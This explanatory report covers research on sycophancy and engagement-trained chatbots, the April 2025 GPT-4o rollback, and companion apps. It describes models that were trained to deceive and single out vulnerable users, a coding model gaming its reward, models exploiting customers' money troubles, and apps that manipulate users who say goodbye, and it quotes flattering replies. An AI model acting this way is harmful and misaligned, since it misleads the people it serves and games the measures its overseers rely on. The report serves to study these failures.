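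The researchers ran their trained models on two of the sycophancy tests from SycophancyEval and on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model completes a sentence offensively. Scores often did not change, even for models trained only on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Yet the harmful habits carried over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained to give bad advice on actions also lied about bookings. The tests did not detect this because they measure other behaviors, such as whether the model repeats a user's wrong answer to a quiz question.

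A developer can look for the problem by checking replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, but outsiders usually have no access to those conversations. Newer tests come closer to actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes one that Williams and Carroll later helped to develop at OpenAI, which generates new replies to real past conversations. Such a test still needs enough conversations with vulnerable people. In the Anthropic study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about three such conversations. They also found that the potential for disempowerment mostly rose with vulnerability, although vulnerable users are not necessarily gameable.

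An average can also hide harm when a model gives everyone the same advice, because that advice may be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model score its safety from 1 to 7. When the scoring model had no information about the user, the advice scored about 5, or "safe". When it received a profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same advice scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Human experts wrote the profiles but did not check the scores, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

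### Two fixes that fell short

To maintain the model's safety training, Williams and colleagues mixed public datasets of safe and helpful replies into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved scores on the public tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the added data was working.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general question about harm, a set of written principles, a five-point scale, and a version that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by questioning whether they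 really wanted to travel. The filter had trouble detecting this, even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see the tool's responses and that hiding an error counted as deception.

The filter detected harm much more reliably in therapy talk and political questions. The trained models still produced harmful replies there, because the borderline conversations that passed the filter were enough to teach the behaviour. Training on real feedback has had a similar problem. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that their predictor of heart reactions sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, since users seldom reward them. Removing such examples with a simple safety classifier helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

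### Was susceptibility too easy to see?

A note that says a user is gullible comes close to giving the model the answer. Williams and colleagues anticipated this objection and, in an appendix, repeated the therapy experiment with four other kinds of clue:

- With no notes, but messages that made it fairly clear who was gameable, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With no notes and only faint hints in the messages, it struggled to tell users apart after a single message but had no trouble after two turns.
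- With identical openings for both groups, it could only find out by talking to the user. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with other users.
- With notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to target those who liked red, again faster than in the original experiment.

The researchers suggest that other clues worked faster because a description of someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. The colour result shows that the clue can be any detail that correlates with a user's ratings, even one unrelated to vulnerability.

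This answers the objection only in part, because half of the users in all four checks were gameable. As the researchers acknowledge, which response earns the higher rating on average when the model is uncertain depends on how common gameable users are. With the invented ratings above, encouragement gains four points if the user is gameable and loses five if not, so it raises the average rating only when the user is more than about 56% likely to be gameable. If half of users are gameable, a clue that is 1.25 times as common among them as among other users is enough to reach that threshold. If only 2% are gameable, the clue has to be about 61 times as common. Explicit notes can be that informative, but a hint in one message usually isn't. The study therefore shows that a model can target a tiny minority when they are clearly labeled and a large group from subtle clues, but not that it can find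 a tiny minority from subtle clues alone.

### Larger models and other training methods

An eight-billion-parameter model is far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Williams and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again increased substantially. They also argued that the cause is imperfect feedback, not the KTO training method, so stronger methods should make manipulation more effective.

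Later work supports this in some settings and contradicts it in others. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They reused three of the original settings, leaving out booking, and made half of the users gameable. They measured targeting by comparing how harmfully each model treated gameable users and other users. Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy talk (a correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting), but more when giving advice on actions (+0.81) and answering political questions (+0.72).

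The therapy prompts told the model that it was a therapist and that the user was vulnerable. In the advice setting, the model was a general assistant, and the clue to the user's susceptibility was how strongly their writing sought validation. Eshuijs and colleagues gradually changed the advice setting to resemble the therapy setting. With the therapist role alone, larger models no longer targeted susceptible users more than smaller models did, but they became clearly safer only when the clue in the writing style was also removed. Larger models seem better at responding to explicit warnings and at detecting a user's wish for approval. The second ability is worrying in ordinary chatbots because their users seldom say they are vulnerable.

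The protection in therapy talk came from safety training rather than model size. Two seven-billion-parameter models without it learned to target users as much as the smallest chat models did. The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model had to produce a harmful reply fairly regularly before training could reinforce it. Williams and colleagues used KTO and selected the highest- and lowest-rated of 160 conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if its rating was high enough.

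The protection can also fail without warning. A model with four billion parameters showed no increase in targeting for the first half of its training, then came to target users more than the two smallest models did. Neither its replies before training nor most safety tests would have predicted this. However, worse scores on one sycophancy test correlated with more targeting in the advice setting (0.87), though not in therapy talk. Ordinary sycophancy tests may therefore give some early warning when the harm is telling people what they want to hear.

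### What real feedback adds

No real users took part in the experiments by Williams and colleagues or by Eshuijs and colleagues. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such models to collect ratings would be expensive and, in a therapy setting, possibly unethical. They point to a study with human raters by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. They argue that those raters should have been harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. They also concede that parts of their simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, and say they wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge, not how often it does.

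If a small minority of users reward harmful encouragement, a model could learn to single them out. But nobody knows how large that minority is. The simulation also supplied a rating for every conversation, whereas real users rate few conversations and their ratings are noisy. With so little feedback from any small group, a model might learn to target its members slowly or not at all.

Large-scale training on real users' reactions has produced results consistent with targeting, but they don't establish it. When Han and colleagues gave the reward for heart reactions the highest weight they tested, users left 28% more hearts in a live A/B test. The increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. They did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, and a more cheerful tone could explain the pattern.

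The clearest parallel with the booking experiment comes from programming. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model twice learned to avoid bad scores without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded examples containing invalid commands, so the model began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, the model asked unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits. Engineers noticed the second problem through monitoring and corrected the reward in both cases. Both behaviors exploited the scoring rules rather than any weakness in particular users.

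Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with than a simulation does, because people trying to get something done are less forgiving. That is plausible for code, which fails visibly when it is wrong. The argument is weaker when a user wants to hear that it's fine to skip their medication, because they may be pleased with the answer for weeks.

### What chatbots remember about users

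Memory features give models the kind of personal information that targeting requires. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students and compared models' personal advice with and without that history. Adding a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

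In a larger test with invented users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile directly before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models by an average of seven percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the rise. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it, so some of the people who most need a second opinion may be less likely to get one.

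Both studies show that models already adjust how much they agree depending on the user, a tendency that approval feedback could reinforce. But neither study trained its models on users' ratings, so the results can't show that such feedback caused the differences.

Many current models will also use a person's difficulties against them when a business tells them to promote a particular option. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to advise customers on everyday choices, then gave each model a hidden instruction to promote the option it had not recommended. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time until the airline's instructions favoured the voucher, and then cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

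Jiang and colleagues instructed models to promote a hidden goal to customers. Fourteen models did so, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. When the nine open models were plainly instructed to promote the goal, the rate of such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher for customers who mentioned financial strain than for those who said money was not an issue. Distress raised the rate by 6.7 points. Customers who had nobody to talk to were no more likely to be exploited, and those who said they understood little were slightly less likely. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any of the instructions. Because the models were instructed rather than trained to promote the goal, the study shows how models can use a disclosed weakness, but not what they learn from users' clicks.

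## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

The experiments with gameable users were simulations, but in April 2025 OpenAI released a noticeably sycophantic model to real people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI withdrew the model within days. The company published two explanations. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published an account based on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts mostly agree on what happened and when, but they differ on what made the model flatter people and how clearly OpenAI's staff had warned about it.

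### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected users to notice little and planned no announcement, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Complaints began right away. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The magazine Fortune described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes a more alarming case in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

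Screenshots like these are a poor guide to the model's usual behaviour. People shared them because they were absurd or frightening, some users were trying to provoke the model, and readers could seldom see the rest of the conversation. But OpenAI's own description was almost as severe. It wrote that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

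OpenAI watched the early feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea as a metaphor and added that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity".

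### What changed in training

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, was much more specific. OpenAI often develops many small changes to training, tests each separately, and then combines them in a single model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, along with others that OpenAI did not name. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial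 on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The thumbs reward could do this simply by taking a share of the total, as in the invented example with two rewards. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly, which fits the mixed results Jain and colleagues later found. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data could have contributed. The data may have changed what the model tended to write before the rewards were applied, but that is a guess.

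Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account. On the Monday, the teams that worked on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to examine what had gone into the update, which staff called HH. They concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The two accounts are compatible, since giving one reward more weight leaves relatively less for the others, but they suggest different repairs. If the only problem was that the thumbs reward had too much weight, OpenAI could reduce it. If several changes were harmless separately but harmful together, reducing one might not be enough, and testing future changes one at a time would miss other harmful combinations. Neither account is strong enough to settle the matter. Four days after the rollback began, OpenAI described its own account as an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote months later and had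 access to staff, but they report the war room's finding in a single sentence and don't attribute it to anyone specific.

OpenAI's posts also leave it unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In the first, the company said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, but in the second it presented the thumbs reward as an addition. Willison, commenting on the second post, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the clicks this way before, though it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the clicks less directly, for example to choose training examples, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta.

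The system prompt may have added to the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the change. By the hacker's account, OpenAI originally instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and later to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". However, OpenAI later replaced the whole model, which suggests that it did not trust a new prompt to be enough.

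Outsiders cannot check any of these explanations, because OpenAI has not published how it weighted the rewards before or after the change. Its posts also do not explain what the primary reward measured or how much more sycophantic HH was than the previous version. The thumbs reward could have made up a twentieth of the total or half of it. Georgetown Law found at the end of July 2025 that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. More may come out through a June 2026 subpoena from New York's attorney general, which seeks company documents on several subjects. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* lists model sycophancy among them.

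### The tests before release

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a new version of GPT-4o, and HH did well on three of them.

OpenAI first evaluated each candidate offline, on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. HH's results generally looked good, including on the tests of behaviour. OpenAI later judged that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. It did not describe how it scored personality, but a test that rewards warmth will score a flattering model highly unless it also checks whether the praise is deserved.

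OpenAI's safety checks could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For its most advanced models, it tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had people try to make the model misbehave. It also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether to release a model. The person most at risk from a sycophantic reply is usually the user, who has no bad intent and may not have asked an obviously dangerous question. A model can answer a direct question about suicide carefully and still praise someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

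Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI was loosening its safety procedures that spring. The Financial Times reported on 10 April that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and on 15 April OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from the risks its framework required it to assess before release. These decisions probably did not determine whether HH was released, because testers with more time would still have been running tests that did not measure sycophancy.

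In the third check, an A/B test, OpenAI gave some of its users the handful of candidates that had scored best for intelligence and safety. HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI has not published the size of the lead, the number of users or the length of the test. Since users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also helped to train HH, its lead on preference proves little. The rise in daily return is stronger evidence, since OpenAI has not described return visits as a training reward. It suggests that many people liked the new version, at least during the test.

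HH failed the last check, in which experienced OpenAI staff talked to each new model at length and judged whether it felt helpful and respectful. OpenAI called this a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so its members did not object to friendliness.

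Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Perhaps the staff used the word among themselves and it never reached the formal test results. If so, OpenAI's statement is accurate but makes the warning sound vaguer than it was. The company's decision to release the update is easier to excuse if it overrode a feeling that something was slightly off than if it overrode a specific diagnosis that turned out to be right.

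### Why HH won

OpenAI said it had to decide whether a few experts' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well in tests and pleased test users. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The way OpenAI worked helps explain the choice. Model Behavior could object, but personality problems did not formally block a launch as a failed safety test did. Return visits, by then an important measure, also favoured HH. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who had come from consumer technology companies, oversaw the update. In early 2023 OpenAI had hired an outside firm to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Some colleagues had found this controversial because researchers there were used to judging a system by how impressive it was. In April 2025, the people who objected had only their judgement to set against the product team's figures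 for what users liked.

A sycophancy test would have given them a figure as well. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, even though its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behavior, said they should not be sycophantic. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but the company had not yet turned that work into release tests. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff were already developing evaluations for sycophancy when OpenAI released HH. Anthropic had built one in 2022, and the test questions from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study were public, so OpenAI had the means to test for sycophancy before the release.

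It is less certain that an existing test would have stopped HH. Many public tests measure whether a model repeats a user's wrong answer or political opinion, but people complained mostly about HH's praise and encouragement. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored normally on such tests. OpenAI would also have had to decide how much sycophancy was too much. If it had only checked whether HH was much more sycophantic than the version already in use, the standard would have been lenient, because that version was sycophantic too.

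### Why test users liked what others rejected

The same model won a comparison among users and then caused an outcry within a weekend. This is partly because OpenAI looked at aggregate ratings and usage, which a few terrible replies would barely affect, while a small share of users is enough to cause an outcry. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users had disliked the update enough to complain, that would have been 500,000 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, and the company has published no evidence that the typical user did.

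A user's opinion of flattery can also change over time. Goldman, who had asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, recalled that it called the material "amazing" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the compliments at first, but then began to wonder whether the model would ever point out a weak idea. A thumbs-up given after the first compliment would have missed that doubt. This experience fits well with OpenAI's first explanation, that it had not considered how interactions evolve.

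Test users also saw only their own conversations. After the launch, people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was praising everyone extravagantly. Praise means less when everyone gets it, so the screenshots may have changed how people felt about replies they would otherwise have enjoyed. OpenAI also has not said whether test users had the same system prompt as the public. If they did not, they may have used a less effusive model.

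The A/B test probably measured accurately which version people preferred while they were using it. The mistake was to treat that preference as evidence that the version was good for them.

### The version that came back

OpenAI described the model it restored as having "more balanced" behaviour than HH. Staff called this version GG, and OpenAI had released it in late March. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG rather than going back further because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

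OpenAI's explanation also does not account for sycophancy in the earlier version of GPT-4o, which the rollback restored. If the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in the April update, it cannot have made the earlier version sycophantic. Perhaps OpenAI had already been using the ratings in some other way, as its first post implies. It may also have chosen the earlier version, like the update, from several candidates partly because users preferred it. Or the sycophancy may have come from the fine-tuning examples, which Yang and colleagues found to be the source of most of the sycophancy in the open models they studied. OpenAI's two posts about the April update do not explain where the earlier sycophancy came from. Readers of only those posts could easily conclude that the rollback had removed the problem, although it had removed only the most conspicuous form of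 it.

### What OpenAI promised

Across the two posts, OpenAI undertook to do the following:

- Revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
- Change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and add guardrails for honesty and transparency.
- Add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and improve its offline tests and A/B tests generally.
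- Treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B results are good.
- Give more weight to hands-on testing by experts.
- Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Let volunteers try some updates in an early "alpha" phase and comment on them directly.
- Announce updates, including subtle ones, and list their known limitations.
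- Give users more control, including a choice of default personalities, and explore ways for the public to influence how ChatGPT behaves.

The promise to block launches is the most significant, because it addresses the decision to release the update in April 2025. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have been enough to stop HH. The rule still depends on managers being willing to act on such an objection when the usage figures look good. The other commitments focus more on catching a sycophantic model before release than on avoiding the conditions that produce one. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Long-term satisfaction should be a better target than a reaction to one reply, but it is still a measure of approval.

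### A weighting error or a predictable result?

One reading of the episode is that OpenAI made a technical mistake and corrected it. Several changes weakened a primary reward that had been restraining sycophancy, and the company noticed within days and reversed them. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, took roughly this view on Reddit, saying that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. The theory of Shapira and colleagues is also compatible with this reading, since the effect of a mixture of rewards depends on their weights. GPT-5 lends it some support as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe that model as less validating than GPT-4o and more likely to challenge delusions, so OpenAI was able to train a less flattering model when it made that a priority.

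Others saw the flattery as a predictable result of training on approval. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the second post by calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, predicted that OpenAI's use of user feedback would inevitably cause more incidents. He argued that models can find shortcuts to a high reward. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may learn to produce bad answers that pass the check, while one rewarded by users may learn to manipulate them.

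Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger's concern dated back to 2020, when people were forming attachments to companions built on OpenAI's technology, so the remark is about the pursuit of engagement in general, not HH in particular. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that developers had deliberately used RLHF to make ChatGPT flatter people because users were extremely sensitive to honest assessments of their personalities. This is one person's account, and OpenAI described the flattery as unintended in its posts.

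The evidence supports a combination of the two explanations. The direction of the change was predictable from Cotra's 2021 warning and the published studies of human ratings. How far HH went probably depended on the weighting, so Shear's "inevitably" seems too strong. But a weighting error doesn't fully explain what went wrong, because the release process counted the error's effects as a success and let it through. GG was also sycophantic, which is further evidence that the problem did not begin with one bad setting in April.

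OpenAI could test the two readings by retraining HH without the thumbs reward and measuring how much of the flattery remained, but it has not published such an experiment. If most of the flattery disappeared, the simple account in the Times would be close to the truth. If much of it remained, OpenAI would need to look harder at its other training data and at how it chooses between candidates.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that anyone could yet fix the problem fully, because developers cannot align a model precisely with the values they want. He told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Users caught HH within a weekend because its praise was ridiculous, but a model that flattered people more skilfully could have won the same A/B test without giving users replies they would screenshot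 and share.

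## Engagement targets and the design of companion apps

OpenAI used return visits to choose between models it had already trained. Some makers of companion apps, whose main product is a continuing social or romantic relationship with an AI character, have gone further and built the reward signal itself from usage. Users don't have to rate anything. If a user sends another message, the previous reply counts as a success, even if the user was annoyed or stayed only out of politeness.

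### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai runs an app whose characters play friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, an early and unusually open account, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how the company replaced paid annotators with its chat logs, which already recorded what users did after each reply. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies was slow and expensive, and the researchers thought annotators would struggle to judge how engaging a reply was.

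The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. The researchers gathered 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each reply, they knew how many more messages the user sent, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and any star rating the user gave. They turned these records into simple labels. Under one rule, a reply was engaging if the user sent at least two more messages, and under another, it was good if the user did not ask for a replacement.

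A small reward model learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation. Chai used it to select replies rather than to retrain the chatbot. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection with N = 4). Choosing from 16 replies lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but it cost more to run and risked slowing the app down. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

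The team then ran a 30-day A/B test in which separate groups of new users got one of three reward models or none. The table shows each model's gains over the group with none. Retention is the share of users active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
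| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. Keeping users talking is evidently a different goal from getting them to return the next month, and users returned more when the app avoided replies they would have rejected.

Star ratings were a much weaker target for lengthening conversations. Chai asked for them on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so they did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length, and one that predicted three stars or more increased it by about 10%. In a separate test, a model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the conversation would continue increased it by 51%. Because that model rewards longer conversations directly, a company whose goal is usage has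 little reason to use ratings.

The paper is a draft with placeholders for some figures, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. Irvine and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves.

### How companion companies train now

GPT-J is now a very old model, but Chai has kept the goal and added stronger methods. In its own timeline, Chai dates the best-of-four system to March 2023 and credits it with a "huge boost" in 30-day retention. By 2025 the company was also using methods such as DPO and GRPO, which change the chatbot itself, according to a press release published by WFMJ as *CHAI AI the Research Lab Has Now Trained a Social LLM*. In the release, Chai advertised that its users spent 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users did, a comparison in which a tool that answers questions quickly would do badly.

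Character.AI, another large companion company, moved in 2025 from building its own models to adapting open ones. According to Pinkston (2025), in *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models*, the company says it uses community feedback and reinforcement learning to make these models more engaging. Blockchain News' *Character.AI CEO First 60 Days Update* gives the aims of this training as higher engagement and emotional intelligence. Neither account explains which user signals go into the reward or how they are weighted.

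Meta has published far more about its AI characters. Nie and colleagues state that their goal is to increase engagement and compare training to climbing a hill whose height represents how much people use the product. The main reward also targeted engagement, because it came from paid annotators who were told to rank replies by how engaging they were.

One of Meta's releases shows what happened when the team optimised too hard against the reward model. The reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, an unusually high share. Yet in the A/B test, active users engaged 2.9% less, and how regularly people used it barely changed. The version also used far more emojis. The team now treats a share above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. This limit is useful, but it is meant to keep engagement rising, and it would not stop a model that raised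 engagement by making people dependent.

### The case for counting return visits

The companies argue that people come back to products they value. OpenAI makes this argument about ChatGPT, and Chai (2026) points out that millions of people enjoy its app every day. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, has defended AI characters as entertainment. In the a16z interview *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, he said that making things up was not a problem for an AI friend and asked what standard people apply to a comic book.

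Some evidence supports the companies. Chai's retention improved most when its reward took account of replies that users had rejected, which suggests that satisfaction brings people back. At Meta, Han and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback and found that heart reactions had the strongest link with retention, ahead of thumbs-ups, while thumbs-downs were linked to lower retention. This pattern is consistent with people returning to things they like, though keen users may simply leave more hearts.

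The comparison with comic books is weaker because a chatbot can respond when someone tries to leave, while a comic book stays the same for every reader. An experiment can test whether people who stay longer after such a response are enjoying the extra time.

### Apps that respond to a goodbye

Before running such experiments for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, and the share rose to more than half in the longest ones. A goodbye is therefore a clear signal to an app that one of its more engaged users is about to leave.

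The researchers then audited six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 responses from each app, and two people judged whether each one was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
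| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average rate of manipulative responses was 37.4% for the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative responses, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to imply that leaving would hurt the character, demand an answer, or tempt the user with something they would miss, such as a selfie. About one in eight manipulative responses described the character physically holding the user back or otherwise refusing to let them go.

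Chai's 2023 labels would encourage replies like these. They marked the last two replies in every conversation as failures, so the reward model could learn to score "Good night, sleep well" low and a question that draws an answer high. Training on heart reactions had the opposite effect at Meta, where the assistant learned to say goodbye too often.

But the audit doesn't show that engagement training caused the manipulation. Chai is the one company of the five known to have used such labels, yet it had the lowest rate. A character may also cling to the user because its creator wrote it as a jealous lover, or because the model learned the behavior from fiction. The manipulative responses came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

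To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral line or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read the same manipulative lines, or a neutral one, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

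| Answer to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

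All five manipulative lines kept people chatting longer than the neutral one did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" line stayed longer than those who got a neutral goodbye but didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did. Whether people had talked for five minutes or fifteen beforehand made no difference.

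The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many still stayed polite, and one reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Each of these messages would count as a success under an engagement metric.

The extra time was short, and some of it is trivial, since anyone told there is one more thing will probably ask what it is. The participants were also paid volunteers who had only just started talking to Jessie, so the results can't show how someone would respond to a companion they had used for two years. The results do show that people can use an app more without enjoying it more, which undermines the argument that usage proves value.

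As the last column of the table shows, begging and physical restraint made people want to quit, so a company that tracked cancellations would have a reason to remove them. The "one more thing" line held people longest and had no measurable effect on their intention to quit. Through testing, a company could end up using the least conspicuous form of manipulation even if no one there intended to manipulate users.

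### Features that build attachment

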